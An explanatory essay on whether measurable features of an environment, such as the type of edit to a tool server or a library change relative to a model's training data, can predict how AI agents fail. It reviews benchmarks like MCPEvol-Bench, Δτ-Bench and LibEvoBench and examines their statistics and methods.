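# Whether environment structure predicts how AI agents break when tools or interfaces change

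## What it would mean to predict an agent's failure from its environment

An AI agent is a language model together with the program that lets it act in steps, by calling tools or operating a screen. Agents repair software, fill in web forms and search company records through interfaces that other people maintain and change. An agent can fail after such a change even though its task is the same.

In a hypothetical case, an office agent schedules meetings through a calendar tool that takes a title, a date and a length in minutes. The calendar's developers rename the "date" field to "start", but users' requests and the calendar behind the tool stay the same. The agent sends the old field name and gets an error. It tries again with the date written differently, gets the same error, and reports that the calendar is unavailable. Another agent, running on a different model, reads the error message,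 corrects the field name and books the meeting on its second attempt.

Could anyone have predicted from something measurable about the environment that this change would cause failures, or can such failures be found only by making the change and running the agent? If developers can predict failures, they can focus their testing on the risky updates instead of rerunning every agent after every edit. Prediction is difficult mainly because the same change can affect agents differently, as in the calendar case, where only one of the two agents broke.

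### Agents, harnesses and tools

A language model takes in text or images and produces text. Everything around it is the harness: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the available tools, the way tool output is returned to the model, and the method for trimming a history that has grown too long. Some papers call this a "scaffold". For each tool, the model receives a tool schema, a machine-readable description of the tool's name, its parameters and the values they allow. In the calendar case, the schema would specify a text parameter for the title, a date, and a whole number for the minutes. Tools often come from an MCP server, a program that offers them to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. One organisation may run the server and another the agent, so a schema can change without the agent's developers changing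 anything.

The harness is part of the agent as defined above, but it can also count as part of the environment, depending on what an experimenter holds fixed. If a web page changes and the agent, including its harness, stays the same, the page is the environment. It makes sense to treat the harness as environment when the experimenter keeps the model and swaps the harness, because the harness is then what has changed around the model.

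Researchers study these failures with a perturbation test, in which they run an agent on the same task before and after a deliberate change to its environment. The result is a paired drop, the agent's score before the change minus its score after. An agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts before the change and 5 of 10 after has a paired drop of 30 percentage points. Comparing scores on the same task keeps differences in task difficulty from being mistaken for the effect of the change. The test measures a failure only after the change is made, so it does not by itself predict one.

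### Simon's scissors

The idea that behaviour depends jointly on an actor and its surroundings is much older than language models. Its best-known form comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found artificial intelligence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted to replace the perfectly rational actor of economics with one whose behaviour fits the information and computing power that real organisms have, in the environments where they live. In 1990 he compared "the structure of the task environments and the computational capabilities of the actor" to the two blades of a pair of scissors.

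Predicting an agent's failure requires knowing something about the agent as well as its environment. *Models of Environment* (2016), a chapter on Simon's method, disputes how later philosophers read his story about an ant that uses its environment to make navigation easier. They took the ant as evidence that much of thinking happens outside the head, but Simon's models include the inner architecture because it limits how far an actor can adapt and because it stays the same from one environment to the next. That constancy is essential for prediction, because what an observer learns about an agent in one setting carries over to another only to the extent that something in the agent stays the same.

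Research on ecological rationality builds on Herbert Simon's scissors metaphor. Researchers write down a simple decision rule (a heuristic), describe the environment in measurable terms, and work out how the rule performs in that environment. Todd and Gigerenzer (2020), in *The Ecological Rationality of Situations*, express this as an equation in which behaviour is a function of the actor's toolbox of heuristics and the environment. On their view, how good a heuristic is depends on where it is used. For example, a patient who always follows the doctor's advice does well where doctors understand health statistics and have no reason to overtreat, but badly where doctors fear lawsuits or earn a fee for every scan.

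Their example from family life comes closer to a calculation. Suppose parents divide their time equally among the children at home, each child stays for 18 years, and births are three years apart. In a family of three, the first child has three years alone with the parents, three years at a half share and twelve at a third, or 8.5 years of undivided care in total. The last child gets the same shares in reverse order. The middle child never has the parents alone and gets 7 years. With births one year apart, the gap shrinks from 1.5 years to half a year, and with only two children it disappears. Records from 1,296 families in Syracuse, New York, show the same pattern: equal time in two-child families, less for middle children in larger ones, and a disadvantage that grows with the spacing. The general pattern follows from one rule and two countable features of the family, the number of children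 and the years between births. The derivation does not depend on the records, but the data come from a 1977 analysis and the equal-shares explanation dates from 2002, so the researchers already had the records when they made it.

### A prediction from cue weights

A cleaner case is paired comparison, the task of saying which of two objects scores higher on some quantity, which Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage studied in *Fast, frugal and fit* (2002). *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) presents the result with the example of judging which of two American cities has the higher rate of homelessness. The cues are yes-or-no facts, coded 1 or 0, such as whether the city has rent control and whether its vacancy rate is below the median.

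A careful judge would give each cue a weight, add up the weights of the cues on which each city has a 1, and choose the city with the larger total. A judge in a hurry could instead use Take The Best, a heuristic that checks the cues from most to least reliable, stops at the first one on which the cities differ, and chooses the city with the 1.

Suppose three cues have weights 4, 2 and 1, and the hasty judge checks them in that order. City A has only the first cue in its favour, and city B has the other two. The careful judge counts 4 for A and 3 for B and chooses A. The hasty judge stops at the first cue and also chooses A. The judges would agree on any other pair of cities too, because each weight exceeds the sum of those after it (4 is more than 2 + 1, and 2 is more than 1). The remaining cues therefore cannot outweigh the first one that discriminates between the cities. The same holds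 for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and for any longer series of this kind, which Gigerenzer and colleagues call non-compensatory.

If the weights are instead 4, 3 and 2, City B's two cues add up to 5 and outweigh A's 4, so the judges disagree. They disagree on every pair of this kind and on no others. Anyone who knows the weights can therefore tell, before comparing any cities, whether the shortcut will change the answer, and on which pairs. This is a real prediction from environment structure, but it is only about whether the two procedures agree, and both judges may be wrong about homelessness.

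The guarantee also depends on the conditions Şimşek gives in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, which are that the cues take only the values 0 and 1 and that the shortcut follows the order and direction of the weights. The argument no longer holds with graded cues, because a difference of 0.1 on the cue of weight 4 contributes only 0.4, while a full difference on the cue of weight 2 contributes 2.

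Şimşek then asked how often real data have this structure, and fitted linear rules to 51 datasets from fields such as medicine, sport and transport. In the versions with yes-or-no cues, the share of fitted rules with non-compensatory weights averaged 17% across datasets, and was below 1% in 32 of them. Yet the first discriminating cue gave the same answer as the full rule in a median of 96% of comparisons. The condition is therefore sufficient for the shortcut to match the full rule, but very far from necessary. This shows that a structural measure can be provably right where it applies and still be a poor guide to how often things go wrong. A forecaster who relied on this condition alone would have warned against the shortcut in most of the datasets, even though the shortcut would have done almost as well as the full rule in most of those.

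Some features of an environment limit every decision procedure. Telling N objects apart takes at least log₂ N yes-or-no cues, so eight cities need three. With only two, some of the cities look identical, and Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that no strategy can then get every comparison right. An agent would face a similar limit if an update deleted the only tool that returns a fact the task requires, and we could predict that failure without knowing anything about the agent. Failure is harder to predict when a change leaves the task solvable, as the renamed calendar field does, because the outcome then depends on what the particular agent does.

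The comparison with Take The Best is limited because its procedure fits into a sentence, while nobody has a written rule for what a language model does when a tool returns an error. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) raise a similar problem in research on people, objecting that ecological rationality depends on researchers to design suitable heuristics by hand. They instead had a language model generate thousands of realistic learning problems, trained small neural networks on them, and compared the networks with people in 15 experiments. The networks predicted individual human choices better than several established models did. This is some evidence that the tasks a learner has adapted to can be used to predict its behavior without a written rule, although in a number of the comparisons the researchers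 first fitted the randomness of the networks' choices to human data.

### Features of the environment and features of the fit

An environment feature is a property that an observer can measure from the environment alone, such as the number of tools, the type of edit, or the colour theme of a page. A relational feature depends on both the environment and the agent. Suppose the calendar's developers renamed their field in March 2025. A model whose training data ended in 2024 can only have seen the old name, while a model with data to the end of 2025 may well have seen both. The calendar is the same for both models, but only the first model's training data ended before the interface changed.

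Simon's account included relational features from the start. Agre and Horswill, in *Lifeworld Analysis*, trace the idea to his early work with Allen Newell on problem solving. Simon and Newell used "task environment" to mean the world described in terms of the differences that matter to a given agent. Two agents with different perception and different available actions have different task environments, even if their physical surroundings and goals are identical. Agre and Horswill think this usage blurs the line between agent and environment, but they keep it because it is useful for analysing tasks.

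*Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues, 2024) compares two networks of the same design trained on different problems. One learned from realistic problems generated by a language model, and the other from artificial problems in which a simple weighted sum always separates the categories. Both were tested on a classic task, sorting eight shapes into two categories under one of six rules. People find Type 1, which depends on a single property such as colour, the easiest, and Type 6, which requires memorising each item, the hardest. They learn Type 2, which depends on a combination of two properties, fairly easily. The network trained on realistic problems came close to the human learning curves, with a mean squared error of 0.03. The other had an error of 0.26, did as badly on Type 2 as on Type 6, and did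 better on Type 4 than on Type 3. Part of the reason is probably that a weighted sum cannot express a Type 2 rule.

Since the six rules were the same for both networks, no measure of the rules alone could have predicted both orders of difficulty, but a measure that included each network's training history might have. Failure may therefore be predictable even when the environment alone does not predict it. Release dates and the end dates of training data are often on record before anyone runs an agent, so a relational feature that compares them can support a forecast. But it cannot be used to judge an update without specifying which agent will encounter it. Saying after a failure that the tool "did not suit" the agent only restates the failure, unless someone could have measured the suitability beforehand.

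### Labels and forecasts

When a study links some property of a change to failure, the finding is stronger evidence of predictability if someone labeled the change before seeing the results. A post hoc label is a category assigned to a change or a failure afterward, as when a developer reads the log of the failed calendar booking and files it under "renamed parameter". Such labels are useful for repairs but are weak evidence of predictability, because a change has many properties and the developer can pick whichever one seems to explain the failure. Other agents may have handled a dozen renamed parameters successfully in runs whose logs nobody read.

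An advance label is a category that someone assigns to a change before running the agents on it. If researchers sort a hundred edits into renamings, deletions and rewordings before starting the runs, the results may turn out not to differ by category, so a difference is informative. But labeling an edit a renaming does not by itself imply whether scores will drop by 5 points or 50.

In a held-out forecast, researchers predict a specific number and test it on changes, tasks or agents that they did not use to build the predictor. The homelessness example, described by Gigerenzer and colleagues, shows why this test matters. Researchers fitted several methods to half of 50 cities and tested them on the other half. Multiple regression, which used all six cues, fitted the first half best, but Take The Best predicted the new cities more accurately while looking up fewer than three cues on average.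 Regression had fitted accidental patterns in the first half, and a formula that closely fits last year's agent failures may have the same problem. The choice of what to hold out also matters, because success on new tasks under a familiar kind of change does not guarantee success under a new kind of change.

### Why unequal drops can mislead

If one change costs one agent 23 points and another agent 7, it looks as though the change cannot have a size of its own. A simple model from educational testing shows that this does not follow. It gives the chance of success as

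P(success) = σ(θ − β), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the agent's ability and β is the task's difficulty, and researchers can estimate both from benchmark results. When θ and β are equal, the agent has a 50% chance of success. Suppose a change to the interface makes a task harder by raising β by 1 for every agent.

| θ − β before the change | Success before | Success after | Drop in points |
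|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 88% | 7 |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 23 |
| −2 | 12% | 5% | 7 |

The environment changes by the same amount in every row, but the curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so a mid-level agent's success rate drops more than that of a strong or very weak agent. Unequal drops alone therefore do not show that the environment fails to predict how agents break. One remedy is to compare log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of percentages. On that scale, all three agents fall by 1.

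Agents that start with equal success rates and drop by different amounts are stronger evidence. If two agents both succeed 73% of the time and the change takes one to 50% and the other to 70%, difficulty rose by 1 for the first and by about 0.15 for the second. No single shift in β produces both drops, so the explanation has to involve the fit between the change and the agent. Even this inference needs care when the scores are averages over many tasks. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest has the same average as one with an even chance on each, but if difficulty rises by 1, the first agent's average barely moves while the second's falls from 50% to 27%. A model that gives each agent a single ability number doesn't fit such a pair even before the change, and comparing the agents task by task would show this before anyone attributed the unequal drops to the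 change.

All of this assumes that the drops are not due to chance. The same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next with nothing changed, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, and one different step early on can change the rest of a long task. Researchers have measured how much results differ between such repeats, called rerun variation, for coding agents. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success on each of 100 tasks and attempts them all twice in an unchanged environment. On average, 21 tasks will go from success to failure (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21) and another 21 from failure to success. A researcher who made a harmless edit between the runs and counted only the new failures would wrongly conclude that the edit broke about 21 tasks.

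Averages are steadier but still noisy. With 50 tasks, one run of each and a 70% chance on every task, the standard deviation of a score is about 6.5 points and that of a paired drop about 9. Comparing the drops of two agents involves four uncertain scores, which raises the standard deviation to about 13. In the example above, one agent falls from 73% to 50% and the other only to 70%. Their drops differ by 20 points, which in a test of this size is about one and a half standard deviations and could easily be chance. Ten runs of each task would reduce the standard deviation of the comparison to about 4 points.

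## Tool servers that change between versions

Renaming a field, as the calendar's developers did, is only one way tool servers change. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed real MCP servers to learn how and how often they change, then built a perturbation test from the results.

For the survey, Liu and colleagues collected the published histories of 515 servers, covering 9,273 versions (about 18 per server) and 6,436 distinct tools. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools a server started with and removed another 22.1%, or 54.6% in total. Servers also gained tools and parameters, and their descriptions got longer. The most common changes included rewording a description, adding a tool and adding an optional parameter. These figures leave out many abandoned servers, because the researchers downloaded 1,461 histories and dropped the servers they could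 not get to run.

Liu and colleagues also contacted 1,869 servers on a hosting platform once a week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. They mainly blamed incompatibilities introduced by updates, because "Bad Request" and "Internal Server Error" were the main errors. But those errors can have other causes, such as a missing credential, so the decline is better evidence that servers stop working than that updates break them. If a server is down and has no substitute, every agent that needs it fails, just as it would if the only tool for a task were deleted.

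### How the benchmark works

Old versions of a server often no longer run, because the libraries and web addresses they depend on have changed. Liu and colleagues therefore made new versions. They turned the changes from the survey into 11 types of edit, which affect whole tools, parameters or descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 chose a type for each server and edited the source code, making one edit per round. It was instructed to keep the original functions working. A second model, DeepSeek-Chat, wrote test cases to check the edited tools. They did this for 123 servers with 1,272 tools.

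DeepSeek-Chat also wrote the tasks, 201 of which remained after filtering. Each task draws on several servers from the same field. On average, an agent sees about 26 tools and needs 4.4 calls to finish. Each model attempts the tasks on the original servers and on the versions produced by three and five rounds of edits. DeepSeek-Chat then reads the log of each run and scores it from 1 to 10 based on how much of the request the agent fulfilled.

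To check the judge, three human experts ranked the runs of each task from best to worst. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.73 to 0.85 with those of three model judges. However, the judge's instructions are inconsistent about redundant steps. One passage counts a requirement as met even if the agent took a redundant route, while another gives no credit for a requirement completed correctly with one redundant call. Agents may therefore have lost some points for taking redundant steps rather than for failing to finish tasks.

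### Equal starts and unequal falls

Liu and colleagues tested twelve models. These are the scores of seven of them:

| Model | Original servers | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −0.38 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −0.96 |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 5.03 | 4.43 | −0.81 |
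| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.38 | 3.21 | 3.41 | +0.03 |

All the models worked with the same edited servers. GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 had starting scores within 0.08 of each other, but Opus lost less than half as much as the other two. A forecaster who rated each edit's harmfulness with a single number would have missed this difference and predicted about the same fall for all three. A separate score for efficient planning would not have helped, because Sonnet and Opus also started almost level on that (6.76 and 6.70).

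Liu and colleagues averaged five evaluations for each score and published the variances. If these variances apply to the whole average, the 0.61 gap between the drops in GPT-5.4's and Opus's scores has a standard error of about 0.28, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be. The difference between GPT-4o and Gemma is clearer, because their scores started 0.19 apart and their changes differ by 0.92, which is more than four standard errors.

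The edits alone therefore do not determine how far performance falls. A forecast might still work if it combined a size for each edit with a general sensitivity to edits for each model. It would fail if one model coped badly with new tools and another with reworded descriptions, and we can't tell from the averages whether models differ in this way.

Models with higher starting scores tended to fall further when the servers changed. Across all twelve models, the correlation between the starting score and the size of the fall is about 0.76. This is partly because a low score has little room to fall. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, was already failing most of its tasks on the original servers. The main exceptions are Opus 4.6 and Gemma, which both fell much less than their starting scores would suggest.

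Scores on individual tasks changed much more than the averages did. Liu and colleagues report a stability score, the average over tasks of μ − σ, where μ is a task's mean score across the three versions and σ is its standard deviation. GPT-5.4 has a stability score of 5.20 and a mean score of 6.74, so its average σ is 1.54. Falling scores alone cannot produce a spread that large. If a task's score never rises between versions and falls by d in total, σ is at most d/√3, so an average fall of 0.99 would give an average σ of at most 0.57. Many tasks must therefore have gained points between versions, either because an edit helped or because the agent happened to do better on that run. Running each task repeatedly on unchanged servers would distinguish between these explanations.

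### The train-ticket example

One task shows how an accurate edit can lower a score. A user asks which high-speed trains run from Beijing to Shanghai next Wednesday morning and wants them added to a travel list. The ticket tool needs a departure station, and its original description allows either a name or a station code. The agent entered the city names, received all the trains between them and got full marks.

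The edited description adds, correctly, that another tool on the same server can look up the station code. The ticket tool still accepts a name. But after the edit, the agent looked up codes first, got one station in each city, and searched only for trains between those two. It left out trains that use other stations, and its score fell to 5.

Another edit added optional minimum and maximum price fields to the ticket tool. On a similar task, GPT-5.4 set both to zero and found no trains, and its score dropped from 10 points to 4. The call would still have worked without either field.

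These cases are consistent with the error counts that a model compiled from the logs for the three strongest models. Invalid calls and wrong choices of tool did not increase significantly after the edits, but planning errors and misreadings of tool output each rose by about a third.

The explanations drawn from these cases are post hoc, though. The Beijing edit added a minimum-price parameter as well as changing the wording. Each version was also run only once, so with more runs the agent might sometimes have looked up the codes under the original description. Experiments that reword a description without changing the function better isolate the effect of wording.

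The agents in this test also began each run with only the current tool descriptions and no record of the original servers. They had no old habits to give up, unlike a model trained before a software library changed. The test therefore mostly measures whether the edited tools are harder to use than the originals for an agent new to both. That may make failures easier to predict, because an observer could try to measure how confusing a toolset is without knowing its history.

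### Does the type of edit predict the damage?

The type of edit is the most obvious candidate for a predictor. Opus 4.5 chose it before any agent ran on the edited server, so it is an advance label. Liu and colleagues estimated the effect of each type from the runs of GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6:

| Type of edit | Average effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Add a tool | −0.96 |
| Add a tool and revise the descriptions of related tools | −0.90 |
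| Reword a tool's description | −0.81 |
| Remove a tool and move its function into another | −0.13 |
| Remove parameters | +0.08 |
| Replace a tool | +0.10 |

The type with −0.90 is called "Tool Integration", but it does not merge any tools. Nine of the 11 types lowered scores. Additions and rewordings did the most harm, and removals did little. This would make sense if agents struggle mainly with having more to read and choose from.

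The estimates are crude. When a server had gone through several edits, Liu and colleagues divided the change in score equally among them. Suppose adding a tool lowers the score by 2 points and removing a parameter has no effect. If a server undergoes both edits, each is assigned a 1-point drop. A typical task uses almost four servers, so after five rounds a single change in score may reflect as many as 19 edits.

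The sizes of these effects are also hard to reconcile with the overall results. The three models lost an average of 0.80 points over five rounds. If at least five edits contributed to that loss, the average is at most 0.16 points per edit. Three types of edit could average around −0.9 only if they were fairly rare or if the calculation left out many of the tasks. The figures are safer to use for ranking edits than for estimating how much one edit lowers the score.

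Opus 4.5 was instructed to pick whichever types suited the server, and to consider removals where content was redundant, so its choice of types was not random either. Removing a redundant tool should do little harm, but this does not mean that removing an arbitrary tool is safe.

Liu and colleagues did not test whether the averages predict results for servers or models left out of the calculation. They could have estimated the effects from two of the models on 80 servers, then predicted the third model's falls on the other 43 servers. Without such a test, the averages only describe these runs.

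### Tasks that fit the original servers

How the tasks were made may explain much of the pattern. DeepSeek-Chat wrote them from the original tools, and Liu and colleagues kept those that a model rated at least 9 out of 10 for solvability with these tools and that passed a check in trial runs. This puts any other toolset at a disadvantage, even one that is just as good overall. It matters most for added tools, which can distract the agent but are unlikely to help, since no task was written to need them.

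Liu and colleagues also tested models on 50 real older versions of the servers, using 86 tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on the current versions and 6.63 on the older ones, a fall of 12.3%. Sonnet 4.6's score fell by 11.7% and Opus 4.6's by 4.1%. They take this as confirmation that the problems in their simulated versions also occur in real ones.

But these scores fell when agents were switched from the current versions to older ones. Developers made the opposite change, which raised scores on these tasks, so the check cannot confirm that updates harm agents. It is evidence that agents do worse on a version other than the one the tasks were written for, whether newer or older.

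This result also fits poorly with the ranking of edits, in which removals were nearly harmless. Servers in the survey tended to grow, so older versions usually have fewer tools and parameters, yet two of the models lost about 12%. This is probably because a simulated removal moves the tool's function into another tool, while an older version may never have had the function. A forecaster would need to know whether a tool's function is still available after the tool is removed, and the label "removal" doesn't specify that.

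The check does suggest that some models are more sensitive to changes in general. Opus 4.6 lost 5.3% under the simulated edits and 4.1% on the older versions, while GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 lost between 11% and 15% in both cases. A model's loss under one set of changes predicted its loss under the other fairly well, although the check covered only three models and one benchmark. This sensitivity is a property of the agent, so measuring it requires running the agent.

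### Two other ways to build successive versions

If adding tools hurts because no task needs them, it should hurt less when the tasks change too. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents ProEvolve, a system that makes this comparison possible. ProEvolve represents an environment as a graph whose nodes are pieces of data and whose connections include tools that lead from one piece to another. A change to the environment is an edit to the graph, and the system generates new code and tasks from the edited graph.

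Li and colleagues' main test is an online shop with 50 chains of versions. Each chain starts from the same shop, adds a capability such as paying in instalments, then adds shortcuts between existing data, and finally removes some tools. Adding a capability raised the success rate of three of the five models, including GPT-5 (from 0.56 to 0.65) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 0.43 to 0.57). The other two barely changed. When tools were removed, all five did worse than on the version just before. GPT-5's success rate fell from 0.77 to 0.45, and it made more calls, which Li and colleagues attribute to repeated attempts to use tools that no longer worked.

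This is nearly the reverse of the ranking in MCPEvol-Bench, where additions were harmful and removals were not. The two results are compatible if the effect of an edit depends on whether the task needs what the edit adds or removes. An observer can often check this before running an agent, so it may be a better predictor than the type of edit alone. However, ProEvolve cannot measure how much this matters, because each version has its own tasks. Without success rates for the same tasks before and after an edit, a change in the overall rate may only mean that the new tasks were easier or harder.

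*Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) keeps its tasks fixed while its tools change. It has 1,588 tasks and six successive versions of a collection of 800 to 900 tools. Between versions, tools change format, split or merge, but every basic function stays available in some form. A program checks whether a run succeeded by comparing the final state of a database with the required changes, so the result does not depend on a model's judgement. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness had the best score, 42.3%.

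For each task and version, Qiao and colleagues compute the smallest number of tool calls that completes the task. If a task needs five basic functions and an update merges two consecutive ones into a single tool, the minimum falls to four. If the update splits one of the five into three tools, the minimum rises to seven. Computing the minimum doesn't require running an agent, so the change in it may help predict how agents will break before they are tested.

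Qiao and colleagues use the minimum number of calls a task needs only to judge efficiency, and their published scores cannot show whether needing more calls causes more failures. For tasks whose minimum rose, they multiply success by the ratio of the minimum to the number of calls the agent made, capped at 1. A higher minimum can raise this ratio even if the agent behaves as before. In one of their tests, GPT-5.5 scored 28.7% on tasks whose minimum had risen and 25.7% on tasks whose minimum had fallen. A plain success rate for each group would be more informative.

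In another experiment, they gave DeepSeek-V3.2 sets of tools with progressively fewer irrelevant or outdated ones, ending with only the relevant tools from the current version. Its success rate rose at each step, but adding the shortest path to the final set brought no further gain. The number of irrelevant or outdated tools in view may therefore predict failure better than the length of the path does. This would also fit the harm from added tools in MCPEvol-Bench. The six versions do not test this directly, because they contain nearly the same number of tools.

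### Valid calls whose meaning changes

A forecast based on tool schemas can also miss a failure. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) studies calls that remain valid after a server changes but no longer do the same thing. For example, when a call leaves out the "private" field, version 1.3.0 of GitHub's MCP server creates a public code repository, while version 1.4.0 creates a private one.

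Suppose a user wants a private repository. The agent reads in the description for version 1.4.0 that repositories are private by default, so it correctly leaves out the visibility field. While the call waits for approval, the operators return to version 1.3.0, and the server accepts the call and makes the repository public. Kim and Kang reproduced this with the real server software, recording the requests locally instead of sending them to GitHub. They also held back calls from a commercial model while they updated an invented tool. All 12 calls then followed the new version's behavior instead of the behavior the model had read about.

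In the GitHub case, the two versions have different descriptions, so comparing them would reveal the risk. For two other servers, the descriptions are identical between versions, so no feature computed from the schema can tell the releases apart. One release of DBHub, which connects agents to databases, executed a call that changed a supposedly read-only database, and a later release rejected the same call. Two releases of a server for the version-control program Git differed in a similar way.

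A tool server's source code can be used to predict what a call to the server will do. Kim and Kang wrote rules for making this prediction from the code, covering one function in each of four servers. They developed the rules for GitHub and for a Microsoft Azure server on two releases of each, froze them, and applied them to 16 other releases that they had chosen without looking at the code. The results agreed with a separate analysis in all 16. This is a successful held-out forecast, but it predicts only the server's behaviour, because the agent has already made its call.

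Across all four servers, the rules worked for 29 of 32 releases. In the other three, developers had reorganised the code, and the system passed each case to a human reviewer. Kim and Kang picked releases around known changes in behaviour, so the proportion may differ for servers in general.

They use these forecasts to decide whether a waiting call may run on a new version. In a test of six waiting calls, three would still have created something private on the new version, and three would have made it public. Their system allowed the first three and blocked the others. Requiring the original version blocked all six, while approving the new version as a whole let all six run. The risk depended on the call even within a single update. For example, a call that explicitly asked for a private repository was safe on either version of the GitHub server.

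## Software libraries that change after a model is trained

Agents that write software depend on libraries, which are collections of functions that other people maintain and update. An agent usually reads a tool's current description at the start of each run, as in the tests of changing MCP servers, but it mostly calls library functions from memory. The model learned those functions from public code written for many different versions of each library.

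*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the plotting library Seaborn. Version 0.13.0 replaced the argument "bw", which controls the smoothing of one kind of plot, with two new ones, "bw_method" and "bw_adjust". When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini for a plot for this version, it still used "bw".

Models learn to continue text the way their training text does, and most code does not state which library version it needs. If 95 of every 100 calls to a function in the training text use an old argument, the model will tend to use it too, even if the other five use the new argument and the installed version accepts only the new one.

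This suggests that two features of how an interface relates to a model's training data might predict failure: whether the interface changed before or after the data ended, and how much of the training text uses each version. The two can give different predictions, because a change made a year before the data ended may still appear in very little of the training code.

### Changed and unchanged functions

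*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing these features. It tracks the public functions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, three Python libraries for machine learning and scientific computing, through 29 versions. It labels a function stable if the parameters are the same in every version, and evolving if developers added, removed or modified the function. These labels come from the libraries' histories, so they can be assigned before a model is tested.

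The benchmark has about 124,000 items in three tasks. In the first, a model fills in a missing call in code from a public project that specifies its library version. In the second, it names a function from a description with the name blanked out. In the third, it recalls a function's parameters for a given version. The models answer in one step without tools, so the results measure what a model remembers, not what an agent can do.

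Cipollone and colleagues combine the results into a robustness score, the Software Evolution Understanding Score. For each library and task, it equals

average of B − 0.5 × D − 0.5 × A, where B = 2SE/(S + E).

S is the model's score on stable functions in one version, and E is its score on evolving ones. B is the harmonic mean of S and E, which is closer to the lower score (90 and 60 give 72, not 75). The formula averages B over versions. D is the standard deviation of E between versions. A is the share of answers on evolving functions that exist in another version but not in the requested one. The final score is the average over libraries and tasks.

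GPT-5.4 had the highest score, 86.0, and the smallest Qwen3.5 model had the lowest, 52.6. The score reflects both robustness and general skill. GPT-5.1 scored higher than Qwen3.5 122B (70.7 versus 60.3) but kept less of its stable-function performance on evolving functions (85.3% versus 87.8%). The gap between a model's stable-function and evolving-function scores does not measure a drop on the same functions, because each score covers a different set.

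All 13 models did worse on evolving functions on average, and the gap widened toward newer releases. These are the gaps for PyTorch, in percentage points:

| Model | Oldest release | Newest release | Oldest, with reasoning | Newest, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.5 | 24.8 | 5.2 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.5 | 20.2 | 5.5 | 17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6 | 11.5 | 4.7 | 10.9 |

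The label and the order of releases predict the direction of the effect for all three models, but its size depends on the model. Letting the models reason before they answered raised their scores, but the gap still grew.

Models do not always fail more often on functions labeled evolving than on those labeled stable. When Gemini 2.0 Flash filled in missing NumPy calls, it got 66% of the stable functions right and 72% of the evolving ones. Several other models also did at least as well on the evolving functions as on the stable ones in that task.

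### Training dates or amounts of code

Cipollone and colleagues tested whether training dates explain the pattern by comparing each version's release date with the end of each model's training data. The training data for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 ended after every version in the benchmark had come out. These models could have been trained on all of the versions, but they still did worse on evolving functions, especially in the newest releases.

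For models whose training data ended partway through the range of releases, scores on evolving functions fell by 4.8 points across the releases before the end date and by another 8.3 points after it. Scores were already falling before the end date, but the larger fall afterwards suggests that the date also matters.

Cipollone and colleagues attribute the decline to how much code for each version existed by the time of training. They rule out the end date partly because scores on stable functions stay flat, reasoning that a release's closeness to that date should have lowered those scores too. This argument is weak because a stable function has the same parameters in the oldest and newest releases, so a model can get it right from old code without having seen the new release. Its score would stay flat under either explanation. The three models with later end dates are much better evidence.

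The amount of code is a plausible explanation, since a survey of about 70,000 projects' dependency files showed that many projects use versions well behind the latest. But the researchers inferred this explanation from the pattern of errors and did not measure the amount of code, so other explanations are possible. For example, recently added functions may be more specialised and so harder to identify from a description.

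They had already collected much of the data needed for a direct test, including 1.4 million uses of PyTorch functions, each from a project whose PyTorch version is known. Someone could count how often each function appears with each version and check whether models fail more on the rare combinations. Public code is only a stand-in for a model's training text, but the counting could be done before anyone tested the model.

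### Telling the model what changed

Cipollone and colleagues added a comment stating the required library version to the code-filling task and found no measurable improvement overall. On evolving PyTorch functions, accuracy changed by 1.2, 1.6 and −0.1 points for the three models in the table. With reasoning turned on, the gains were still only 1.7 to 2.8 points. If the models had known each version well and lacked only the version number, the comment would have solved the problem.

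This may be partly because the models made few version errors that stating the version number could correct. With the version stated, function names from the wrong version rarely made up more than 2% of the answers on evolving functions. More often, the model chose a wrong function that existed in the requested version. Version errors were more common when models recalled parameters, where about 4% to 14% of the parameters they listed belonged to another version.

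The researchers also gave Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool for 16,444 code-filling items. The model never used it, even though every prompt stated the version. Access to current documentation does not help an agent that fails to detect when it needs to search.

Showing a model an error message is more effective than telling it the library version. Misra and colleagues wrote 328 problems about real changes in 26 libraries, using versions from 2014 to 2023 that were mostly covered by the models' training data. Each prompt stated the version, and the researchers ran the answer against hidden tests with that version installed. The leading models of mid-2025, such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved about 48% to 51% of the problems. Those models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The study also had no matching set of problems about unchanged functions, so it is unclear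 how many of the failures were due to the version.

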